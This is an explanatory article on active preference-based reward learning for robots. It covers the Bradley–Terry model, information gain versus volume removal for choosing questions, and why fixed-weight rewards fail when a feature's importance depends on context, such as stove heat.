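# Active preference queries for reward learning when the relevant feature depends on context

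## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants without asking the person to program it. The person sees two options, such as two ways for a robot arm to reach across a kitchen, and picks the better one. A program uses these answers to work out a rule for scoring behavior, and the robot then acts to score well. In the active version, the program also decides which two options to show next, because people will answer only a limited number of questions.

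Learning a reward gets difficult when the importance of a feature depends on context. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) describe a robot that has to get past a stove to reach the kitchen counter. When the stove is off, the arm can pass straight over it. When the stove is warming up, the arm should keep some distance so that the rising heat does not damage its hand. When the stove is on high, it should stay further away still. The person values safety over speed equally in all three cases, but the distance to the stove matters more for safety when the stove is hotter.

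### States, features and weights

A *state* is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. In the simulated scenes that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built, a state is a list of 23 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, nine for the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two for object properties such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup in the robot's grip. Some scenes use only two of the three objects. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states that describes one whole motion of the robot.

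A *feature* is a number computed from a state that may matter to the person. The distance from hand to stove is one. For a trajectory, the program typically adds up the feature's values along the way. A *reward function* is the rule that turns all this into a single score for a state or a trajectory, and the usual choice in robotics is a *fixed-weight reward*, a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

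Suppose two features matter in the kitchen, clearance from the stove and quickness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's weights are 4 for clearance and 2 for quickness. A slow detour around the stove (clearance 1, quickness 0) scores 4 and a fast path over it (clearance 0, quickness 1) scores 2, so the robot should take the detour.

That answer is right beside a hot burner but unreasonable beside a cold one, and the formula gives it in both cases because the weight of 4 applies at any temperature. Stove heat is part of the *context*, the parts of the state that change how much a feature matters. A feature's *saliency* is how much it matters in a given context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep weights for the trade-off between safety and speed, and build the effect of context into the features themselves, which they call calibrated features.

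### Why people compare instead of scoring

An engineer could try to set the weights by hand, but this often takes a lot of knowledge about the particular task (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*). Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of setting a table, where a good reward has to cover the layout of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people who don't want a knife pointing at them. The right balance also varies between users.

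A robot can also learn a reward from demonstrations, but guiding an arm with many joints through a good motion is hard even for experts. People may also demonstrate something they don't want. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite their earlier finding that people expect to like a self-driving car that drives as they do but prefer a more defensive one.

The remaining option is to judge what the robot does, with either a score or a comparison. Researchers who defend comparisons usually assume, as in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested a similar idea in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, with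 100 people in each. Some people gave numbers and others compared pairs, and the researchers checked how often each method put a pair in the wrong order. For the areas of circles, direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time and the order implied by the numbers was wrong 18% of the time. For distances between cities, the figures were 17% and 46%. Comparing was faster and had the lower error in all seven tasks, though the error rates for product taglines were close, at 29% and 31%. Taglines have no right answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between people.

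None of those tasks involved a robot. A comparison also yields at most one bit of information, much less than a score from 0 to 100 can in principle carry. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give the better final estimate only if their noise is low enough.

The evidence from robotics is thinner. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people frequently gave different ratings to trajectories that earned about the same total under the simulator's written reward. The ratings may be noisy, or people may have been judging something the written reward leaves out. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives some support for the second explanation. Five volunteers compared pairs of motion clips, and for some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower written reward, because a motion that scores well can still look clumsy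 or indirect. If so, human ratings are a better measure of motion quality than they appear to be, and hand-written rewards are a worse one.

### From answers to a belief about the weights

People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, least of all when the two are close. The standard way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its advantage in reward:

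P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The chance that a person picks one path over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the kitchen, when the stove is hot, the detour has a reward of 4 and the direct path has a reward of 2. The difference is 2, so the chance that the person picks the detour is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the difference were 0, the chance would be 0.50, and if it were 4, the chance would be about 0.98.

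In a user study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts got 12.8% of their pairwise comparisons wrong, close to the 12% that the formula gives for an advantage of 2. This match doesn't test the model, because the formula predicts many errors on near-ties and hardly any on clear cases, and an average over all pairs can't show whether errors follow that pattern.

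How noisy people's answers are can also depend on what else they are asked. Many researchers model this noise by multiplying the reward difference by a rationality coefficient, β. When β is zero, the person answers at random, and when it is high, she almost never errs. Basu and colleagues estimated β from a few pilot users who compared simulated drives. Their estimate was 1.6 when users only compared drives and 5.65 when users also said which feature lay behind their choice. If one drive's reward is higher by 0.5, that increase in β raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.69 to 0.94. Some of the improvement may come from the questions themselves, since the program favored pairs that differed in only a few features when it also asked about features.

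The robot, of course, does not have the weights. It has a *belief*, a probability for every set of weights that the person might have. Each answer changes the belief by Bayes' rule, which Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write as

new belief(w) ∝ P(answer given w) × old belief(w)

Suppose a robot already has the weight on quickness, which is 2, and must learn the weight on clearance, which is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4. The stove is hot, and the person chooses the detour over the direct path. Later, the person chooses the detour again from another pair of paths with the same differences.

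| Weight on clearance | Belief at the start | Chance of picking the detour | Belief after one answer | Belief after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

No answer rules out a weight completely, because the person might have made a mistake. If a weight implies that many of her answers were mistakes, it becomes less and less probable.

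Real problems have several weights, and each can take any value, so the program works with a large random sample of candidate sets of weights. Doubling every weight doesn't change how the options rank, so Biyik and colleagues cap the overall size of the weights and learn only their proportions. When the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, a common shortcut is to drop the belief and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the same Bradley–Terry formula. Torne and colleagues train their reward model this way.

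Because of the subtraction in the formula, an answer is direct evidence only about features on which the two options differ. If both motions pass the stove at the same distance, the clearance terms cancel, and the person would answer the same way whatever weight she puts on clearance.

### Four kinds of question

So far the person has compared two trajectories and said which she prefers overall. Biyik and colleagues start both from the same state so that they are comparable. Her answer takes into account everything that happens along the way, which can make the choice hard. Torne and colleagues note that if one motion is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which she should choose.

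The person can also compare two states. She sees two frozen scenes, such as the robot's hand directly above the stove and the hand off to one side, and again says which she prefers overall. Both kinds of comparison are called *preference queries*. Frozen scenes have an advantage when context matters because each scene can have its own stove temperature, whereas two motions from the same starting state normally share one.

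The robot can also ask a more specific question, about one named feature. In the *contextual feature query* of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, the person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a feature such as its distance from the stove. The robot's hand might be equally close to the burner in both states, with the burner cold in one and glowing in the other. The person can ignore everything else, such as whether the robot is also tilting a full cup over a laptop.

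Other researchers bring features into the question differently. Basu and colleagues first ask which of two trajectories a person prefers overall, then which feature was most responsible for that preference. Ten people taught a simulated car with and without the extra question. When they later chose between the two driving styles, they picked the one learned with the extra question 74% of the time. Torne and colleagues let people name their own standards of comparison in plain language, such as speed or carefulness, and pick a winner on each. Across six manipulation tasks, their robots outperformed robots trained on overall preferences or on success and failure alone by 38 percentage points. Both results suggest that asking only for an overall preference misses information people could easily give. Neither group set out to test whether a robot can learn that a feature matters in one context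 and not in another.

Finally, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) lets the person answer "About Equal" and adds a number δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person can notice. The chance of picking A becomes 1 / [1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B)))], the chance of picking B is the same formula with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ at 1, the value used in the paper's simulations, the chance of "About Equal" is 46% when the two rewards are identical and 22% when they differ by 2. With δ at 0, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

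Ties are among the most useful answers when a feature matters only sometimes. If the stove is off, and the person says that a hand above it and a hand far away respect the stove distance equally well, the robot has evidence that distance doesn't matter when there is no heat. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues accept ties both in overall preferences and in judgments of a single feature. The interface in *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning robot tasks from compared motion clips, had no tie option, so its labelers had to pick a side even when they saw no difference. "I don't know" is different from a tie. Basu and colleagues let people skip the question about which feature was responsible, and the program then learns from the comparison alone.

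### Where the method came from, and why answers are scarce

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set the pattern for this line of work in robotics. A person compared pairs of continuous trajectories from a simulated car, and the program chose each pair to narrow down the possible reward weights as fast as it could. Active preference learning is older than that paper. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were motivated by robot swarms, where an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate its part. They found in simpler simulated problems that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent behavior.

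Answers are scarce because each one takes a person's time and provides at most one bit of information. The ten labelers in *PAWS* each made 50 comparisons per task, and Bıyık and colleagues asked each participant 30 questions in each experiment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained complex new behaviors in simulation with about an hour of human time, which they considered a large saving.

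A few dozen answers can teach a robot much of what a person wants when it has only one weight per feature to learn. If a stove may be off, warm or hot, the robot has more to learn, because it must find out both how the person trades safety against speed and when distance from the stove affects safety. Sadigh and colleagues observed that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training, so a robot that has asked only about a cold stove has little information about what the person wants when the stove is on. This raises the question of which comparisons let a robot learn that a feature matters only sometimes.

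## How the next question is chosen and how many are needed

To look for comparisons that reveal the effect of context, a program first needs a way to estimate how much any comparison will teach it, before the person answers. Planning the best whole sequence of questions in advance takes far too much computation, so programs choose a question, wait for the answer, and choose again. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues use a loop with these steps:

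1. Simulate many random motions and pair them up to make a pool of candidate questions. Their pool has 500,000 pairs.
2. Draw a random sample of sets of weights from the current belief. Probable weights come up often in this sample and improbable ones seldom.
3. For each pair in the pool, work out what answer each sampled set of weights predicts, and turn these predictions into a score.
4. Show the person the pair with the best score, update the belief with the answer, and go back to step 2.

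After the last answer, the average of the sampled weights can serve as the learned reward. The motions in the pool don't have to be good. A person's choice between two clumsy reaches past the stove, one near it and one far from it, can still show how much they care about distance. In later work, Biyik and colleagues note that a program can learn the true reward from bad motions alone, as long as the pool covers the range of feature values well.

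### Volume removal

The 2017 driving paper by Sadigh and colleagues scored questions by *volume removal*. When an answer comes in, each candidate set of weights keeps only part of its probability. A candidate that gave the answer a chance of 0.9 keeps 90%, and one that gave it a chance of 0.1 keeps 10%. The volume removed is the total that disappears before the program rescales what is left to add up to 1. If the candidates give option A an average chance of p, the expected removal is

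volume removed = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is largest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5. The rule therefore favors questions whose answers the program can't predict, which sounds sensible.

However, p can be 0.5 for two different reasons. Half the candidates may predict A and half B, or every candidate may give A and B equal chances because the two options are equally good. Bıyık and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical options reach the maximum score. Whichever one the person picks, every candidate loses exactly half its probability, so rescaling restores the original belief.

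Near-identical options are almost as bad. If a robot thinks the person's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 meters per second, volume removal leads it to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the candidate speeds in half, but she can't tell the two motions apart.

Volume removal had still worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best question usually stops at a local maximum instead of the global one, and that local maximum may be an informative question. This makes the method fragile, because a better search could produce worse questions. The flaw disappears if the person may answer "About Equal", since identical options then no longer get the top score.

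### Information gain

*Information gain* is the expected fall in the program's uncertainty about the reward from one answer, in bits. Many papers call it mutual information. Bıyık and colleagues write it in a form that is easy to compute:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer. H is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer.

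The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known, which comes from her own difficulty in choosing. A question scores well when the program can't predict the answer but the person would find the question easy, whichever candidate describes her. Volume removal doesn't account for the second term.

In the kitchen example, suppose the weight on quickness is 2 and the weight on clearance is either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Beside a hot stove, the probability of choosing the detour is 0.88 if the clearance weight is 4 and 0.12 if it is 0. The average prediction is 0.50, so the first term is 1 bit. The uncertainty under each candidate weight is H(0.88) = H(0.12) = 0.53 bits, so the expected information gain from the answer is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

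| Question | Chance of A, first candidate | Chance of A, second candidate | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical motions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two nearly identical motions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Detour or direct path | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Clean pass or collision | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the first three questions equally, even though the person's answer to the first would be uninformative. Both criteria reject the last question because everyone would answer it the same way.

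It takes more answers to find out whether a feature matters at all. Suppose one candidate reward function favors A by a reward difference of 4 and the other is indifferent. If the person has to pick a side, an indifferent person will pick A half the time, which is the same answer someone who favors A would usually give. The answer therefore provides only 0.26 bits of information. If the person can also say "About Equal", with the threshold δ at 1, the answer provides 0.41 bits. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the information in "About Equal" answers sped up learning in three of four test systems and made little difference in the fourth. The option still helped when the program was not given the user's δ.

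Choosing questions one at a time ignores how they might work together, but the resulting loss of information is limited. Bıyık and colleagues show that, for a finite pool of questions and setting aside sampling errors, this approach gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best possible sequence if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, 30 questions chosen one at a time would capture at least 95% of the information in the best sequence of 10.

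They also tested the theory with people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. Half of each person's 30 questions came from volume removal and half from information gain, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal gave them several pairs they couldn't tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in the two simulators. At the end of the simulator tests, people watched one motion optimized for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain.

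The study shows that information gain beats volume removal, but it had no group of randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show whether information gain beats random selection. In the paper's simulations, users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones. Information gain has remained a standard choice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, uses it to pick each comparison.

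### What a number of answers can teach

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, which sets a minimum number of questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give this limit as the reason learning from preferences takes so many answers. Suppose a robot has to tell 128 candidate rewards apart. Six answers can form only 64 patterns, so some candidates would remain indistinguishable. Seven answers are enough if the person makes no mistakes and every question splits the remaining candidates in half.

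Mistakes quickly raise the number of questions needed. If the person answers correctly 88% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.47 bits, so the seven bits take about 15 answers. At 75%, they take about 37. These are minimums because they assume that the pool always contains a question that splits the candidates evenly, and because noisy answers never make the robot completely certain.

Letting a weight depend on context increases the number of candidate rewards. Suppose the 128 rewards come from combining 8 possible weights on clearance with 16 on quickness. If the weight on clearance can differ when the stove is off, warm and hot, there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 16 = 8,192 candidates, and the minimum number of answers rises from 7 to 13. This increase is modest, but the robot can only reach the minimum if its questions cover all three temperatures.

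Researchers usually plot accuracy against the number of questions. In simulations they often measure accuracy by *alignment*, which is 1 when the learned weights have the same proportions as the true ones and about 0 when they are unrelated. A typical curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because the first few answers rule out large groups of candidate weights and those that remain rank most pairs of options the same way. When they rank a pair differently, the two options are often so close in reward that the person's answer is nearly random.

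The earlier example with three candidates, which have clearance weights of 0, 2 and 4, shows the effect. The first choice between the detour and the direct path is worth 0.32 bits. If the person picks the detour, a second question of the same kind is worth 0.20 bits, and if she picks it again, a third is worth 0.12. A program can slow this decline by changing the question, but can't stop it. If only two candidates remain and they predict 0.55 and 0.45, it takes almost 140 answers to gain one bit.

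A curve can also flatten because none of the candidate reward models is right. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated users of assistive robots whose preferences were not simple weighted sums. A weighted-sum reward model's error in predicting those preferences stayed above 10%, however many answers it had. The same can happen when a weight should rise with the heat of the stove but every candidate keeps it fixed. Information gain does not detect this problem because it measures only disagreement among the candidates.

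A more flexible reward model let Park and Collins count the questions needed to reach 10% error. Asking random questions took 958, selecting them by information gain took 563, and their method took 413. Their method is designed for cases where the robot doesn't yet know what each of its settings will do to the user. It values a question by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty across a whole region of close calls, including uncertainty about what the settings do. With noisier answers, all three methods needed more questions, but the relative advantage of selecting questions over asking random ones grew.

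These counts are far higher than seven because the simulated rewards were arbitrary smooth curves and the test included many comparisons between nearly equal options. A robot with four weights to learn needs far fewer. In a study with ten people, 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving in simulation.

Bıyık and colleagues decide when to stop by giving each question a penalty, measured in the same units as information. They stop when no question in the pool is expected to provide more information than its penalty. They prove that this is optimal for a program that maximizes information minus the penalty. The information expected from a question can only fall as answers accumulate, so if no question is worth asking now, none will be worth asking later. The penalty can also reflect how hard a question is to interpret. In one test, they gave questions a lower penalty when the two motions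 differed mainly in a single feature.

Information gain counts every bit equally, including bits that would not change what the robot does. If the robot would take the detour whether the weight on clearance is 4 or 5, it has no practical reason to find out which. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead have the robot estimate how much a question would improve its performance and ask only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold.

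A driving study with 22 people compared this method with two others. One asked at random moments, and the other asked whenever the program was uncertain about how well its best action would turn out. The new method deviated from people's preferred speeds by 8% on average, compared with 11% for random timing and 15% for the uncertainty rule. It never asked the same question twice in a row, whereas the uncertainty rule did so about eight or nine times on average. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask, because it may remain after the person has answered.

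### Asking in batches

The person has to wait while the program chooses the next question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, found that choosing one question at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Choosing ten at once cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds per question. In the later work by Biyik and colleagues, the time fell from a range of 36 to 146 seconds to about 3 seconds. A batch also lets several people with the same preferences answer at the same time.

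Part of the saving came from picking each batch from a ready-made pool, whereas the slow version searched through all possible motions for each question. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could bias the comparison, but argue that batches would still be faster because the program has to sample weights and score questions only once for every ten answers.

The ten highest-scoring questions make a poor batch because they tend to be near-copies of one another, so once the person has answered one, the program learns little from the other nine. The program could look for the best set of ten, but even a shortlist of 200 questions has about 22 quadrillion possible sets.

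Other ways to avoid near-copies take less computation. One is successive elimination, in which the program finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left. Another uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability rule that gives higher probability to sets of questions that score well and differ from each other. In tests with 100 simulated users per task, the program learned fastest with the second method in four of five tasks and with successive elimination in the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions was the worst method or tied for worst.

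Even a varied batch has the drawback that the program chooses the tenth question without knowing the answers to the first nine. In a simple test system, Bıyık and Sadigh found that batches needed fewer answers than random questions but more than one-at-a-time selection. Batches were clearly faster in elapsed time. Both papers suggest starting with small batches and then making them larger, since the early answers are the most informative.

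### Neural reward models and the limits of active selection

To calculate information gain, a program has to sample many candidate rewards from its belief. This is practical when the reward has four weights, but a neural network may have thousands or millions. Even a bell-shaped belief over that many weights needs a number for every pair to record how their uncertainties are related. Researchers have usually trained several separate networks instead and treated them as the sample.

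Zhou and Biyik reduce the number of values their program has to estimate. The program first trains a network on eight answers, records how the weights move during training, and finds the 200 main directions of movement. It assumes that any good reward can be reached by moving the weights along these directions. Its belief is a bell curve over 200 numbers, one for each direction. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, adjusts the curve's center and spread. The program can then draw 100 networks from the belief and compute information gain as before.

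This involves several approximations. The true reward may lie outside the 200 directions. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two quite different explanations of the same answers. The filter also replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight line near the current best guess.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded motions that includes simulated walking, maze navigation and a robot hand that twirls a pen. The program asked a simulated user 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and the user answered wrongly roughly 5–15% of the time. They scored each method by how early and how well it predicted answers to questions outside the pool. They ran every method both with questions chosen by information gain and with random questions.

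| How the method represents its belief | Gain in score from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve over 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| One network with random connections switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Bell curve around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Samples of the last layer's weights only | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

Choosing the questions instead of asking random ones clearly helped three of the five methods, but it did little for the new one, whose active and random versions Zhou and Biyik describe as on par. With chosen questions, the new method beat the five separate networks by 0.05, so even its random version was ahead of them by about 0.04. On these tasks, improving how the belief was represented helped more than improving the choice of questions. The new method also took 12 minutes, compared with 780 for sampling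 the last layer, which predicted about equally well.

The advantage of active selection depended on other conditions too. When the program chose questions by how much its sampled networks' predictions differed, or by how uncertain the predicted answer was, the new method did no better than with random questions. With crowdsourced answers from real people, active selection didn't help any of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a single reward can't capture. Simulated robots trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward.

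The clearest negative result comes from language models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between their own responses, with other AI models as judges. Compared with random selection, active selection did not meaningfully increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round of training took about 20 times as long. One exception was a small model trained to be harmless, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. Active selection largely prevented this.

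That study is weak evidence against information gain, because it tested a different rule. It first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in reward. A large estimated difference often means the model can already predict the answer. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) had more success using a rule that combined uncertainty and variety to tune a controller that plans several steps ahead. Twenty comparisons chosen this way gave performance close to that from a set of 280.

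Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because nearly every pair in their pool was already informative. This may not be true of other pools. If the stove is on in one in 50 questions, a robot that asks 30 random questions has about a 55% chance of never asking about a hot stove.

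## Why fixed weights fail when the stove may be on or off

A robot that asks about both hot and cold stoves can still learn the wrong thing if its reward model has a single weight for distance. A small example shows why. Let d be the distance from the hand to the stove and e the directness of the path, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let h be 1 when the stove is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the person's true reward is

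R = 4hd + 2e

She always likes a direct path, but she cares about distance only when the stove is on. The robot asks her to choose between "far" (d = 1, e = 0) and "near" (d = 0, e = 1). When the stove is off, far scores 0 and near scores 2, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 0.12 chance that she picks far. When the stove is on, far scores 4 and near still scores 2, so the chance rises to 0.88.

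The robot models reward as R = ad + be, with fixed weights a and b. Far always scores a and near always scores b, so the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other depends only on a − b and can't change with the stove. But a − b should be −2 when the stove is cold and +2 when it is hot.

Given enough answers, the program's estimate of a − b converges to the value that reproduces the overall share of "far" answers. If the stove is on in 10% of the questions, that share is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 19.5%, which corresponds to a − b of about −1.4.

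| Questions with the stove on | Share of "far" answers | Learned a − b | Path the robot takes, hot or cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | −1.9 | Near |
| 10% | 19.5% | −1.4 | Near |
| 30% | 35% | −0.6 | Near |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 80.5% | +1.4 | Far |

At 10%, the robot passes close to the hot stove. More answers make the robot more certain of its estimate without correcting it. The standard error on a − b falls from about 0.36 after 50 answers to about 0.11 after 500, but the estimate is still wrong by 3.4 whenever the stove is on.

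At 50%, the robot is indifferent in both contexts, although the person has a clear preference in each. Biedenkapp's *Contextual Intelligence* gives a simpler version of this case, with two actions and two contexts, in which the better action in one context is the worse one in the other. A learner that doesn't know the context can't work out which action to take, however long it trains.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Stove heat qualifies even though the robot can measure it, because the model doesn't use it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also counts situational factors as hidden context. Siththaranjan et al. prove that, with hidden context and unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry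 model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others.

Fixed weights fitted to people's choices can rank options differently from their average reward, because each choice counts as one vote however much is at stake. Suppose a hot stove would destroy the robot's hand, so the 4 in the true reward becomes 40. The person now picks "far" almost every time the stove is on. But if the stove is on in 10% of questions, the overall share of "far" answers rises only from 19.5% to 20.7%, and a − b moves from −1.42 to −1.34. The robot still goes near the stove, even though staying far is now better by 2 points on average. If people gave numerical scores instead, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average reward.

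### Information gain treats hot and cold questions alike

Choosing questions by information gain doesn't solve the problem. With a weighted sum, the calculation uses only the feature differences between a question's two options, as the equations in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) show. The far and near options differ by +1 in distance and −1 in directness whether the stove is on or off. Each candidate set of weights therefore makes the same prediction with the stove on as with it off, so both versions of the question have the same information gain.

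In the earlier example, b is 2 and a is equally likely to be 4 or 0, so the question is expected to yield 0.47 bits whether the stove is on or off. The program asks with the stove off, the person picks near, and the probability that a = 4 drops to 12%. It asks again with the stove on, she picks far, and the probability returns to 50%. Both are the answers she would usually give, and together they are good evidence that heat matters. But the program's belief is the same as before the two questions, and under its model the answers can disagree only if one of them was a mistake.

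Later the program stops asking this question. Once only candidates with a − b between about −1.5 and −1.3 remain, they all predict nearly the same answer, so asking it would yield about 0.001 bits of information.

*Asking Smarter Questions* uses information gain to favor questions whose trajectories differ in the features the robot is unsure about. This works for features that have a weight in the model, but stove heat has none, so the criterion doesn't favor questions that vary it.

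The criterion works once the candidates include a reward that depends on heat. For example, one candidate could be 4d + 2e, in which distance always matters, and the other could be the true reward, 4hd + 2e.

| Question | Chance of "far" if distance always matters | Chance of "far" if it matters only when the stove is on | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far or near, stove on | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
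| Far or near, stove off | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Now the program would ask about the cold stove, which is the right question. The fault is in the set of candidates, and statisticians have studied this kind of fault more generally. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that when the assumed model is wrong, information gain can favor experiments that look highly informative under that model but turn out not to be. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out that active learning uses the model both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions, so a wrong model harms both.

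Asking about hot and cold stoves equally often helps only if the model can represent how the reward depends on heat. With fixed weights, it can make the model less accurate. Tang and colleagues split a model's squared error into the error of the best version of the model, the gap between that version and the one learned, and an interaction term. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot could observe the reward advantage of far directly, as −2 when the stove is off and +2 when it is on, and that the stove is on 10% of the time in daily use. The best single number is then −1.6, with an average squared error of 1.44. A robot trained on equal numbers of hot and cold questions would instead learn 0. The interaction term is zero here, but the gap adds 2.56, for a total error of 4.

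### The two missing terms

The simplest model that can represent the person's reward adds two terms:

R = ad + be + g·hd + k·h

The weight g is how much more distance matters when the stove is on. The weight k is the value of the stove being on, wherever the hand is.

The advantage of far over near is a − b when the stove is off and a + g − b when it is on. Answers to questions asked with the stove off show that a − b = −2, and answers to those asked with it on show that a + g − b = +2, so g = 4. The robot needs both kinds of question because g has no effect when the stove is off, and with the stove always on, the robot can learn the sum a + g but not how much of it would remain with the stove off.

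The weight k is harder to learn. It cancels if both options show the stove on, and it appears in neither score if both show it off. Asking the person to choose between far and near at the same temperature therefore teaches the robot nothing about k, however many times it asks. The robot has to ask about two states that differ in heat, such as a hand right above a hot burner and a hand right above a cold one.

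This might seem harmless, since the person's choices at each temperature come out right whatever k is. But compare k = 0, which gives the reward used so far, with k = −4:

| State | Reward if k = 0 | Reward if k = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stove off, near | 2 | 2 |
| Stove off, far | 0 | 0 |
| Stove on, near | 2 | −2 |
| Stove on, far | 4 | 0 |

In both columns, near scores 2 points higher than far when the stove is off and 2 points lower when it is on, but k changes which stove setting gives the best score. With k = 0, the best state is far from a stove that is on, so a robot that could reach the knob would turn the stove on and then keep its distance. With k = −4, it would turn the stove off and take the direct path, which is surely what the person wants.

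k matters when the robot can change the context. Biedenkapp distinguishes contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity or a building's layout, from those that an agent's behavior affects, such as its battery level. The environment imposes the stove's heat on a robot that only carries cups past the stove, but a robot that also cooks can change the heat.

In some applications k can safely stay unknown. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) learn how a powered brace should assist a person's ankle at different walking speeds. They only compare settings tried at the same speed, and they note that such comparisons don't identify how much better one speed is than another overall. Their device doesn't need that information, because it only has to find the best setting for the person's current speed. A household robot that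 can turn the stove's knobs does need k, and will usually have to ask about frozen scenes to learn it.

### The same problem in decision analysis

Decision analysts described the assumption behind fixed weights long before robots asked people questions. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, restate a definition from Keeney and Raiffa's work of 1976. A group of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the remaining ones if a person ranks its values the same way whatever the remaining ones are, as long as they stay fixed during the comparison. If x₁ and x₂ are two settings of the group, and y₁ and y₂ are two settings of everything else, then

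x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂

A weighted sum of distance, directness and stove heat requires, along with stronger conditions, that the person rank combinations of distance and directness the same way at every stove heat. In the kitchen, the person prefers near to far when the stove is off and far to near when it is on, so no fixed weights on distance and directness can be right.

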